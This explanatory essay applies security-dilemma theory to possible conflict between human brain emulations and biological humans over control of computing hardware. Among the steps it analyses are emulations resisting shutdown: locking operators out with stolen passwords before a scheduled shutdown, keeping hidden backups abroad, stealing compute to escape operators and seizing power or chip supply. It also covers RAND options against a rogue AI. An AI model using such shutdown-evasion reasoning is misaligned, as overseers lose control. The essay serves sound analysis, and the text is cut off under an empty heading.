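# The security dilemma between brain emulations and biological humans over control of computing hardware

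## Brain emulations and the security dilemma

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. An emulation would live only as long as its chips, data centres, power supply and networks kept running. At least at first, biological humans would own all of these and would hold an off-switch, meaning any way of stopping an emulation, from a software command to cutting the power. Each side would have reason to fear the other, because humans would be sharing their computer networks with minds that could be copied as easily as files and might think much faster than they do.

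Each side could therefore do the other grave harm, and both would know it. That knowledge could push one side to seize the hardware before the other did, or it could keep both from trying. Scholars of international relations have studied this kind of problem between states since the middle of the twentieth century. In what they call the security dilemma, the steps one party takes to be safe make another less safe, though neither wants to attack.

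### What an emulation is

Brain emulation means taking a particular brain, scanning its structure in detail and constructing a software model of it, according to Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who is quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014), a news item on the ethics of the work. A 2013 paper by Eth and colleagues lists four technologies that emulation requires: a way to scan the brain, a way to turn the scan into a model, a computer to run the model, and a simulated body and environment for it. The paper's abstract appears in *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

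With present methods, the scan destroys the brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how technicians chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software then traces the nerve cells from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. A person who became an emulation this way would have no body to go back to if the hardware failed.

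Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish a simulation, which matches the original's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It will write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

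An emulation in the strict sense would probably start out with human motives, presumably including a wish to go on living, and these could affect whether it comes into conflict with biological humans. 80,000 Hours counts inherited motives as a possible advantage of emulations over other kinds of artificial mind, but cautions that the motives might not last in so alien an environment and that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel to begin with.

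Unlike the people they came from, emulations could be copied by anyone who holds the file, could run faster than a brain on fast enough hardware, and would need computing hardware to run at all. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, concludes from copying and speed that one uploaded brain "could turn into a vast population of hyperfast thinkers". But more copies and faster copies both need more chips and power, so whoever controls the hardware decides how many emulations there are and how quickly they think. An emulated population that wanted to grow would have to get more machines, by purchase or otherwise.

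### Where the work stands in 2026

The most complete work is on the fruit fly. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring map of the whole brain of an adult female, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (the contacts through which neurons signal to one another). Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley turned the map into a running model. When they switched on the virtual neurons that sense sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that unfolds the proboscis, as it does when a live fly tastes something sweet. They then tested the model's predictions on living flies and confirmed some but not all of them.

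In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human brain.

The word "uploaded" is an overstatement. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be started from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the Berkeley researchers measured from what they assumed. Only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts came from the map. A machine-learning system predicted from images which signalling chemical each synapse uses. The researchers gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure those cell by cell.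 The map also doesn't show how a contact changes when the animal learns.

A larger map has since set off a second wave of excitement. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*..., announced in September that the research centre HHMI Janelia, Google and partners had mapped a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* puts the total at over 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed the demonstrations whose code he could find, judged that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

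Work on the human brain is much less advanced. Researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the resolution of single synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified there. The closest thing to a running human brain is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China, described in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026). The Fudan team used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips to simulate all 86 billion neurons for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120th of natural speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's head, which was a million times too coarse to show single cells. The result was not a copy of that researcher, and the speed that makes emulations sound formidable is still a forecast.

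Forecasts of the first human brain emulation differ by decades. Schons, who led the 2025 report, thinks one is possible by the late 2040s at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that work on brains of under a million neurons succeeds first. He puts his margin of error at 20 to 50 years. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* The median guess was around 2045 for a millimetre-long worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, which is later than even the far end of Schons's margin. Neither forecast deserves much trust, because Schons relies on trendlines and talks with people in the field, and the survey had low response rates. Fewer than one in eight of the memory specialists it reached replied, and about one in fourteen of the general neuroscientists. The median respondent also gave only about a 40% chance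 that anyone could, even in theory, make a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain.

Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will pool data from many brains. He places the transfer of one person's memories and personality a step further up "the speculation ladder". A generic emulation would have no family, property or former life as a citizen, so fewer humans would have a reason to protect it, though Schons does not draw that conclusion.

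### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The historian Herbert Butterfield described the same situation in *History and Human Relations* (1951) and called it an "irreducible dilemma". Butterfield attributed the dilemma to fear and human sinfulness and thought it lay behind all war. Herz attributed it to anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority stands above the parties to protect them from one another, and he did not think the dilemma explained every war.

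Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma as one in which "policies which increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others". He reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum that shows this reasoning. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, argued that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built one, that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone did, and that if both built, the railways would cancel out after both countries had spent a good deal of money. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis remarks that Nicholson never mentions the possibility of neither side building.

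For a situation to be a security dilemma, four conditions have to hold:

- No authority stands above the parties that could protect each from the other.
- Neither party can be sure of the other's intentions.
- Both want safety rather than conquest.
- The means by which each defends itself also threaten the other.

Herz, Butterfield and Jervis wrote about human beings, and the listed conditions may not all fit emulations. The most doubtful is the absence of a higher authority, because emulations would be created inside a country with courts and police. However, the condition would still hold if the law did not protect emulations, or if the state itself held the off-switch, because the only higher authority would then be a party to the dilemma.

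Uncertainty about intentions is easier to grant, at least over several years, because emulations and governments could both change. But either side may want something other than safety. Scholars often cite the Second World War as a war without a security dilemma, because Nazi Germany wanted conquest and its neighbours were right to fear it. If some emulations wanted to rule, or some humans wanted emulations as slaves, the other side would face a real threat rather than a security dilemma.

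Measures that one side takes to protect itself can threaten the other. Emulations might store spare copies of themselves in several countries as insurance against a power failure, and humans would then see minds that nobody could switch off. Humans might add a second off-switch in case one emulation became dangerous, but that switch would also threaten every other emulation in the building. In Jervis's account, how much such steps frighten the other side depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones.

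That makes the dilemma a matter of degree, though this is disputed. Jervis and the defensive realists who follow him think that states can sometimes all be safe without frightening one another. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer reply that no state can ever be certain of another's intentions, so rivalry between great powers never ends. For emulations, the disagreement is over whether any way of dividing or guarding the hardware could resolve the dilemma.

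Fear is only one cause of conflict. In the spiral model, fearful parties answer each other's defensive steps until they fight, and the remedy is restraint and reassurance. In the deterrence model, a greedy party attacks because its opponent looked weak, and the remedy is visible strength. Each remedy makes things worse if the other model applies. Suppose emulations begin renting servers abroad. If they fear a shutdown, a human threat to cut the power will drive them to seek more servers. If they are preparing to take over, a promise never to cut the power gives them the time they need. The humans would see the same rental contracts in both cases. The deterrence scholar Paul Huth notes that a threat can backfire when the other side takes it as a sign of a coming attack.

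A party may strike first for one of two reasons. In a preemptive seizure, it takes control of hardware because it thinks the other side is about to strike. For example, emulations in a data centre might learn that its owners have ordered a shutdown for midnight, and lock the operators out at eleven. In a preventive seizure, it takes control because it believes the other side will be stronger later. For example, a government might take over every data centre that hosts emulations while only a few hundred emulations exist, because it expects millions within ten years. The distinction matters for peacemaking because the two fears need different reassurances. The emulations would have no reason to lock the operators out if they had proof that nobody had ordered a shutdown, whereas proof that the few hundred emulations were peaceful would do little to reassure the government, which worries about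 what millions of them might want.

### Writers who have come near the question

Little of the literature on brain emulations uses the term "security dilemma", but several writers have discussed parts of the problem. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that publishing the technology openly makes it safer if people can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be the more dangerous course. The paper tentatively favours the view that the computers can be secured. Its conclusion concerns openness, but computer security would also matter greatly in a struggle over hardware, because it largely determines how easily one side could take machines from the other.

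Hanson's *The Age of Em* imagines the society that brain emulations would build. In Scientific American's summary, emulations dominate the economy while some biological humans live at the margins on income from investments in emulation companies. The reviewer doubts that this would last, because such clever minds should find a way to take that income too. The reviewer also notes that Hanson's emulations live in a few giant cities, so a few big bombs could destroy their whole population. Each group is therefore vulnerable to the other, but the reviewer does not discuss what either would do about this in advance. Eth and colleagues came closer to that question in 2013. They considered whether the culture around the technology would become cooperative or competitive to be one of its two largest uncertainties, and thought moderately cooperative use was the most likely outcome.

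The fullest treatment of war between humans and minds in computers, Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), is about artificial intelligence. It applies the bargaining model of war, which asks why two sides fight when a deal would leave both better off, to AI with broadly human abilities. Goldstein finds two causes of bargaining failure especially likely: poor information about the other side, and commitment problems, in which a deal that both prefer to fighting collapses because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. The argument needs some adjustment for emulations. Part of Goldstein's case about information rests on how hard it is for humans to interpret AI systems. 80,000 Hours suggests that emulations could be easier to interpret than other forms of AI because humans have long experience of human minds, although humans still often deceive one another.

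## How each side could harm the other through computing hardware

Any bargain between humans and emulations would depend on what each side could do to the other if the bargain failed. Writers on the ethics of emulation tend to describe the threat from humans in a single phrase. Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo, asks when humans should "pull the plug". But a data centre can be shut off at several points, and different people control them.

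### What humans could do

The literature on emulations does not discuss individually the ways humans could use hardware to harm them, so the table is based on ordinary facts about data centres and the chip industry.

| Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | Whether humans can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shutdown | Anyone with administrator rights: the operator, or the customer who rents the machines | Seconds to minutes | Yes, if someone saved the emulation's state |
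| Cutting the power | The operator, the power company, the government | Seconds if backup power is off, otherwise hours or days | Yes, back to the last saved state |
| Cutting the network | The operator, telecoms companies, the government | Minutes for one building, though the emulation keeps running | Yes |
| Withholding chips | A few manufacturers and their governments | Years | Yes, after a delay for manufacture |
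| Physical destruction | Armed forces, or a saboteur | Minutes to hours after the order | No for the hardware; for the emulation, only if a copy exists elsewhere |

A software command is the quickest way to stop an emulation and also the easiest for an emulation to block. An emulation that stole the administrator's password could lock the operators out. It would have a harder time stopping an engineer from opening the circuit breakers by hand.

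A data centre can keep running after a power company disconnects it. Many sites have batteries that last some minutes and diesel generators that can run for a day or more, so somebody has to turn those off as well. When the power does fail, the chips lose whatever is in their working memory, including data from every other customer with work running in the building.

Cutting off the network connection is the mildest measure humans could take against an emulation in a known building. The emulation would go on thinking, but it would lose its work, its outside contacts and any chance of sending copies elsewhere. Against emulations that had already spread to many countries, humans would have to disconnect much of the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines that problem for an artificial intelligence rather than an emulation. Vermeer,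 of the American research organisation RAND, considers shutting down the global internet, deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system, and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics. According to 112.ua's *How to Kill a Rogue AI*, a news summary of the work, the internet has so many cables and so much redundancy that disconnecting it could be practically impossible.

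Cutting off the chip supply would work much more slowly. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A handful of governments could therefore keep new hardware from almost anyone, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A similar ban aimed at emulations would let existing ones keep running but cap their number, which would fall as old chips failed.

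Physical destruction does the most harm to bystanders, at least on a large scale. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres across a continent would also hit the hospitals, water pumps and telephones of the people who ordered it. A conventional bomb on one building would not, which is one reason it matters how many buildings emulations occupy.

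Whoever controls the hardware can also do things to an emulation that may be worse than shutting it down, such as reading or altering its memory, or copying it and running the copy elsewhere. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery and exposed secrets. Copying leaves the original untouched, so the victim might never find out. An emulation could therefore have good reason to want control of its own hardware even if it were certain that no human would ever shut it down.

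### Pausing and deleting

An operator pauses an emulation by saving its state, meaning the condition of every simulated neuron and connection at one moment, and then halting the program. The emulation experiences nothing until someone loads the state and restarts the program. It then continues from where it stopped, although its job and friends may have changed in the meantime.

Only deleting every copy of an emulation closely resembles killing. Because the scan has already destroyed the biological brain, the memories and character are then lost as completely as when a person dies.

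Many shutdowns would fall somewhere between the two, because the last saved state would be out of date. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI person called Shriya who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a new Shriya wakes up with her memories as they stood in March. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video-game character returning to a save point. He thinks the accident would have been much more like death if the last backup had dated from when she was five years old, so death becomes a matter of degree. The argument applies equally to emulations, because it requires only a mind that someone can save and restore.

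Schwitzgebel also holds that someone who secretly deletes Shriya's backup wrongs her even if she never needs it, because the deletion puts her at risk. In a dispute over hardware, that would make an archive of saved emulations a target in its own right. Humans who wiped the archive might say that they had not touched any running emulation, but the emulations would still have lost their protection against every other way humans could harm them through hardware.

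Emulations might disagree about how bad it is to lose one copy. Hanson expects them to make copies for short tasks and to think of a copy that ends as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the same of groups of copies that care more about the group than about any member, but thinks that emulations concerned with their own survival would try to escape deletion. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. If emulations were divided in the same way and an operator deleted a running copy but kept yesterday's backup, some would think the copy had lost a day of memories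 and others would think the operator had killed someone.

Even a clean pause depends on someone being willing to end it. In Gizmodo, Sandberg also asks about the alternative of storing an emulation indefinitely. A stored emulation cannot object or ask when it will be restarted, and if nobody restarts it, the result for it is the same as deletion. Emulations would have less reason to strike first if humans could reliably reverse shutdowns and emulations believed they would.

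Some humans would object to switching off an emulation. Sandberg warns in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after, and that researchers might not be ethically free to shut them down. The people running the emulations could therefore be the least willing to switch them off.

### How much hardware one emulation would need

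How easily humans could use these methods depends on how many machines each emulation occupies. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the computing requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation has to include. A 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common unit for counting AI hardware, can do about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain models use. An emulation would therefore need the arithmetic power of about fifteen H100s at the low end of the range and about fifteen quadrillion at the high end.

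*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives a narrower estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation running at human speed. The calculation starts from a fairly detailed model with 170 trillion synapses, taken from the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. Updating every synapse ten thousand times per simulated second takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 200,000 H100s, and reading the synapses from memory that often would require even more. But neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so nearly all the updates change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal reached it would need far less arithmetic.

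Memory then becomes the limit. The state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the computer has to keep all of it ready, even for inactive synapses. One H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 of them. The lower estimates assume that programmers can discard the weakest synapses, which nobody has yet shown to work in a detailed brain simulation.

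These figures are rough. The memo was written with help from an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which according to the memo wrote most of the appendices, where the detailed chip accounting appears. The range also depends on the chosen level of biological detail, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not claim to know which level is right.

If the estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s per emulation is right, a cluster of 200,000, about the size of the one xAI had built in Memphis by 2025, would run 5 to 20 emulations. The memo puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that stock would run 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of it would run 20. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips for one emulation would draw 7 to 28 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. Even 7 megawatts is as much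 as several thousand American homes use.

Early emulations would therefore be few and easy to find. On this design, each would also have to run at a single site, under one operator, because the chips that run one mind have to exchange results after every step of the simulation. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond, in which time a signal travels only about 20 kilometres through optical fibre. A few companies would host nearly all emulations, and an executive at one of these companies could shut down a large share of emulations with a single order. Backup copies could be stored anywhere, but could run only at another site with tens of thousands of free chips.

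A sponsor could shut down an emulation for financial reasons, without any hostility toward it. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, running an emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. Storing its 3 to 5 petabytes of data at ordinary cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte per month would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a month, about as much as two hours of running it. Shutting it down would be an obvious way for a sponsor in financial trouble to save money, and the emulation could not easily tell a budget cut from the first move in a campaign against it.

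The size of an emulation's state also makes an emergency stop more dangerous than the table suggests. If the site's batteries lasted five minutes, the operator would have to write 10 to 17 terabytes per second to save one emulation before the power failed. Few storage systems outside the largest supercomputers can write that fast. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, but he is describing a later world with cheap, purpose-built hardware.

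### What emulations could do

Emulations could harm humans by breaking into computers, by acting faster than humans can respond, by copying themselves, and by refusing to do work that humans have come to depend on. They could also steal computing time, which Eckersley and Sandberg have analysed in the most detail.

An emulation would start with only the hacking skills of the person whose brain it came from, so a handful of emulated scientists would be no match for the security staff of a large cloud company. An emulated security expert would be more dangerous, partly because someone could save the expert's state at a moment of peak alertness and start every task from there, so the expert would never be tired or bored. Shulman, discussing ordinary office work, thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any task that takes under an hour. Many steps in breaking into a network are that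 short, as are many steps in defending one. A successful intruder could take over the off-switch or attack the power grid, and could harm biological humans by disrupting the computers that their hospitals and water supplies depend on.

Estimates of how fast emulations would think differ widely. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed over a wide range, and treats a thousand times human speed as typical. In the memo, early emulations run at up to about five times human speed. At a hundred times human speed, the chips would have one microsecond for each step, which is about how long a single message between chips and its reply would take. Faster chips alone would not remove this obstacle, though specialised machines with much shorter connections might.

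If a government committee deliberates for eight hours during a crisis, an emulation running at five times human speed has forty hours to prepare, and one running at a thousand times human speed has eleven months. Governments would also need time to find out who had attacked them, and emulations that had carried out the attack could use that time too. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as one of their main needs.

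People who write about emulations worry most about their ability to copy themselves. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that digital minds could spread across all existing hardware as fast as software can be copied. Early emulations would copy slowly. One mind of 3 to 5 petabytes would take three to five days to cross a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and a network operator who was watching would notice. The copy would then need thousands of free chips at the other end to run.

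The uniformity of copies could matter as much as their number. All copies of one saved state start with the same loyalties. Shulman suggests testing a candidate exhaustively, copying the one that passes, and replacing each copy with a fresh one before its views have time to drift. He thinks such copies could staff a military or police force with no internal disagreement. Copies of one committed person would have much less reason than human conspirators to fear informers. But a human government could use the same method with a loyal emulation and have the copies guard the data centres. Copies also share weaknesses, so a deception that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

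Finally, emulations could withdraw their labour, which would not require breaking into anything. In Hanson's forecast they do most of the world's work, and the economy doubles in size every few weeks. Shulman reaches a similar picture by the same economic reasoning. As long as an emulation can earn more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody has a reason to make another copy, so wages fall to the rental price. In such a world emulations could stop work together, and humans who switched them off would lose their own income and perhaps the staff of their power stations.

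Hanson assumed in 2016 that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived, an assumption that looks much weaker in 2026. In the memo's forecast, by contrast, an hour of work from an early emulation would cost $8,000 to $40,000, against about $200 for a senior human professional, and AI systems would do most of the same work for far less than either. If so, humans would lose little by switching emulations off, and emulations would have far less to bargain with.

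### Theft of computing time

Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of brain emulation is closely tied to the balance of power between attackers and defenders in computer security. They frame the issue as one of property rights in CPU cycles, or processor time. If owners can enforce those rights, emulation appears comparatively safe. If processor time is easy to steal, the arrival of emulation is more likely to destabilise human geopolitics. One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins".

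Hardware security would matter so much partly because emulations can be copied, so more computing time means more workers. If owners control their machines, a group that wants a thousand more workers has to buy or rent the computing time. Owners can refuse, the price rises with demand, and rivals can see the group growing. If computing time is easy to steal, the group with the best hackers gets the most workers, and it can make many of them hackers too.

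Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusion is about rivalry among human powers and needs adjusting for a conflict between humans and emulations. A human thief could use stolen computing time only as a resource, but an emulation could also run on it, out of reach of the operator who could previously shut it down. Each theft would therefore weaken humans' means of controlling emulations as well as strengthen the emulations.

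Humans would also have motives to steal emulations. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate them to be greater than for any existing software, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does. A criminal might copy an emulation against its will and run it on stolen machines, so a government that treated any emulation found there as an invader could punish the victim of a crime.

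Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively hold that computers can be secured. Hanson lends this some support, since he expects surveillance, better operating systems and tiny physical identity tags to make property easier to protect in a world of emulations. But the law in his world is largely run by emulations and for them, so it gives biological humans little assurance about their own machines. Criminals also already steal computing time on a large scale by infecting other people's computers and using them to mine cryptocurrency, which counts against both views. The victims often don't notice because each loses only a little. An early emulation could not be run this way, because it needs ten thousand or more tightly connected chips, and any operator would notice the cost within hours.

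Cheaper computing would remove that protection. If the cost of the necessary hardware halved every three years, it would fall about a hundredfold in twenty years, and the money that now buys a 200,000-chip cluster would run 500 to 2,000 emulations instead of 5 to 20. After thirty years it would have fallen about a thousandfold, and one emulation would cost as much to run as 10 to 40 H100s do today, or two to five ordinary AI servers. A university department or a mid-sized company could host one, as could a thief with access to a badly guarded server room. Humans who wanted to use the off-switch would first have to find the machines. Vermeer's drastic options are meant for that kind of problem, since he assumes a rogue system that has already spread around the world.

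The change need not be gradual. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated many possible orders in which the necessary technologies, including computing power, might mature. If scanning or neuroscience matures last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and there will be enough computing power to run a great many emulations as soon as the first one works. Sandberg found that this excess could be extreme. In that case, humans would never have the period in which only a few emulations run in a few known buildings.

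Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that brain emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since the initial population of emulations would then be larger. In a struggle over hardware, a larger initial population would be harder for any single group to dominate, but also harder for humans to switch off.

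Forecasts of when emulation will arrive do not favour the safer order, in which it arrives while computing is still expensive. Schons's forecast of the late 2040s would leave about twenty years for hardware to get cheaper, and the neuroscientists' median forecast of 2125 would leave a century. If either is roughly right and computing keeps getting cheaper, a giant cluster will probably be able to run more than the estimated 5 to 20 emulations by the time the first one exists.

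## How one side's defences come to look like an attack

A private power supply would protect emulations from a shutdown, but it would also take away humans' surest way of stopping an emulation that had become dangerous. Many of the steps that either side could take over hardware would likewise protect that side while threatening the other, some much more than others. Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* gives the standard way of sorting such steps. He wrote about states, so extending his argument to emulations is an analogy, and it fits imperfectly in places.

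### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis defines attack as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates this offence–defence balance into two questions, one of which is whether a dollar of defence cancels more or less than a dollar of forces that could attack. If fifty cents of defence cancels a dollar of attack, a rival can answer $100 million of new forces with $50 million, the first side needs only $25 million to answer that, and the race dies out. If it takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million, and keep growing.

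The other question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. Where striking first is better, a crisis can end in a war that neither side wanted. Each side also judges the other more harshly in such conditions. Governments that expect frequent, short wars respond to a neighbour's purchases before they know what they are for, and they take ambiguous acts as signs of aggression.

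Jervis's second variable is whether the weapons that protect a state also allow it to attack. If they don't, a peaceful state can make itself safer without frightening anyone, and it gets early warning of trouble, because an aggressor has to buy weapons that a peaceful state would not. Fortifications are his clearest example of a defensive weapon, since they cannot move. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Many weapons fall in between. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". But the British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, said that although nobody could draw a fine line, practical people could still recognise what lay well to either side of it.

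Combining the two variables gives four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive steps look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Attacking is the best way to protect what one has, so peaceful parties behave like aggressors. | A security dilemma exists, but peaceful parties can usually find policies that leave both safe. Most of history looks like this. |
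| **Defensive steps look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful parties can show what they are and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. Peaceful parties have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter more than the actual balance. Europe before 1914 comes closest to the doubly dangerous world, because its leaders expected attack to win quickly and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. But trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe would have been doubly stable if its leaders had understood their weapons.

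A party's willingness to trust another also depends on how much it could lose by doing so. A large state can survive being cheated or surprised, so it can wait to see what the other side does. As Adam Smith told a friend who feared that war would ruin England, there is "a great deal of ruin in a nation". Individual people are easy to kill, so they cannot safely wait. Ten emulations in one building would be similarly vulnerable, and on Jervis's reasoning they would be quick to see threats and slow to trust, whatever their characters.

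### Four steps and how they look from the other side

A remote off-switch is the hardest step to interpret. A peaceful owner might use it once in ten years, to stop an emulation that had broken into a hospital's computers, but a hostile owner could use the same device, wiring and staff to stop every emulation in the country before any of them knew. The switch is useful because it works quickly and without warning, so by Jervis's rule about surprise it counts as offensive no matter who holds it.

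Designers could make the switch less frightening with safeguards such as requiring two people to operate it on site, or saving every emulation's state before the power goes off. But any delay would also help a hostile emulation, especially a fast one. A remote switch might also be hacked. Jervis notes that owners of bombers and unprotected missiles have to use them before an enemy destroys them on the ground, and a switch that might soon stop working would similarly tempt its holder to use it while it still works.

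A guarded power station is like a fort. It stays where it is, and its guards threaten nobody who keeps away. Emulations would have to hire humans or run robots to guard it. Peaceful emulations would want one to protect their electricity supply, but hostile emulations could also use one to attack other people's networks without fear of having their power cut. Forts can help attackers in this way. Churchill reported that in 1936 the German Foreign Minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their foreign policies once German fortifications made it impossible for France to march into Germany.

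The size of the station would be some evidence. If it were ten times larger than its owners needed, others would ask what the extra capacity was for. Neville Chamberlain asked a similar question in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons.

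Even a modest power station run by emulations could alarm humans, depending on how the humans expected to stay safe. It would matter little if they trusted their network security to keep hostile emulations out, but it would take away their protection if they relied on being able to cut the emulations' power. Jervis describes the same effect with nuclear weapons. Neither superpower could protect its cities, so each relied on the other's fear of retaliation. A missile shield over a city could not itself kill anyone, but it would have let its owner attack without that fear, so some arms controllers treated city defences as offensive and wanted to ban them.

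While an emulation's copy is stored on a foreign company's disks, it cannot think, earn money or break into anything. A peaceful emulation would keep the copy as insurance against fire, bankruptcy or a careless operator, and a hostile one would keep it so that humans could no longer end its plans by switching off the original.

Observers could judge whether backup disks were defensive partly by checking for computing hardware nearby. An early emulation could run only on a large cluster, so disks with no cluster nearby would be almost purely defensive, while disks beside a large idle cluster would be less clearly so. This clue would become less useful as chips got cheaper. Secrecy is also an ambiguous sign. Jervis treats concealment as a mark of offensive weapons and quotes a mid-nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper writer who held that anyone carrying a hidden dagger had prepared himself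 for homicide. But a peaceful emulation would have good reason to hide its backup, since humans who knew where it was could delete it.

**A cap on chips** is the slowest of these steps and the easiest to interpret, for anyone who reads its detailed terms. Humans could fix a total and let emulations replace worn-out chips if they only wanted to limit the emulated population, or set the same total and forbid replacements if they wanted emulations to die out. If one chip in twenty failed each year, an emulation on 20,000 chips would need a thousand new ones annually, so its prospects under the two rules would differ within months.

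Even under the generous rule, emulations would depend on a supply that humans could stop. States in that position have often tried to control the source. Jervis attributes part of Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War to its need for secure supplies. Emulations worried about their chip supply would have a similar motive to gain control of a chip factory, and the attempt would alarm humans.

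Inspectors could therefore tell whether a side was peaceful from its chip caps and the disks it kept abroad. They could not tell from its off-switches, and could tell from its power stations only if humans had some other protection.

### Attack and defence in computer security

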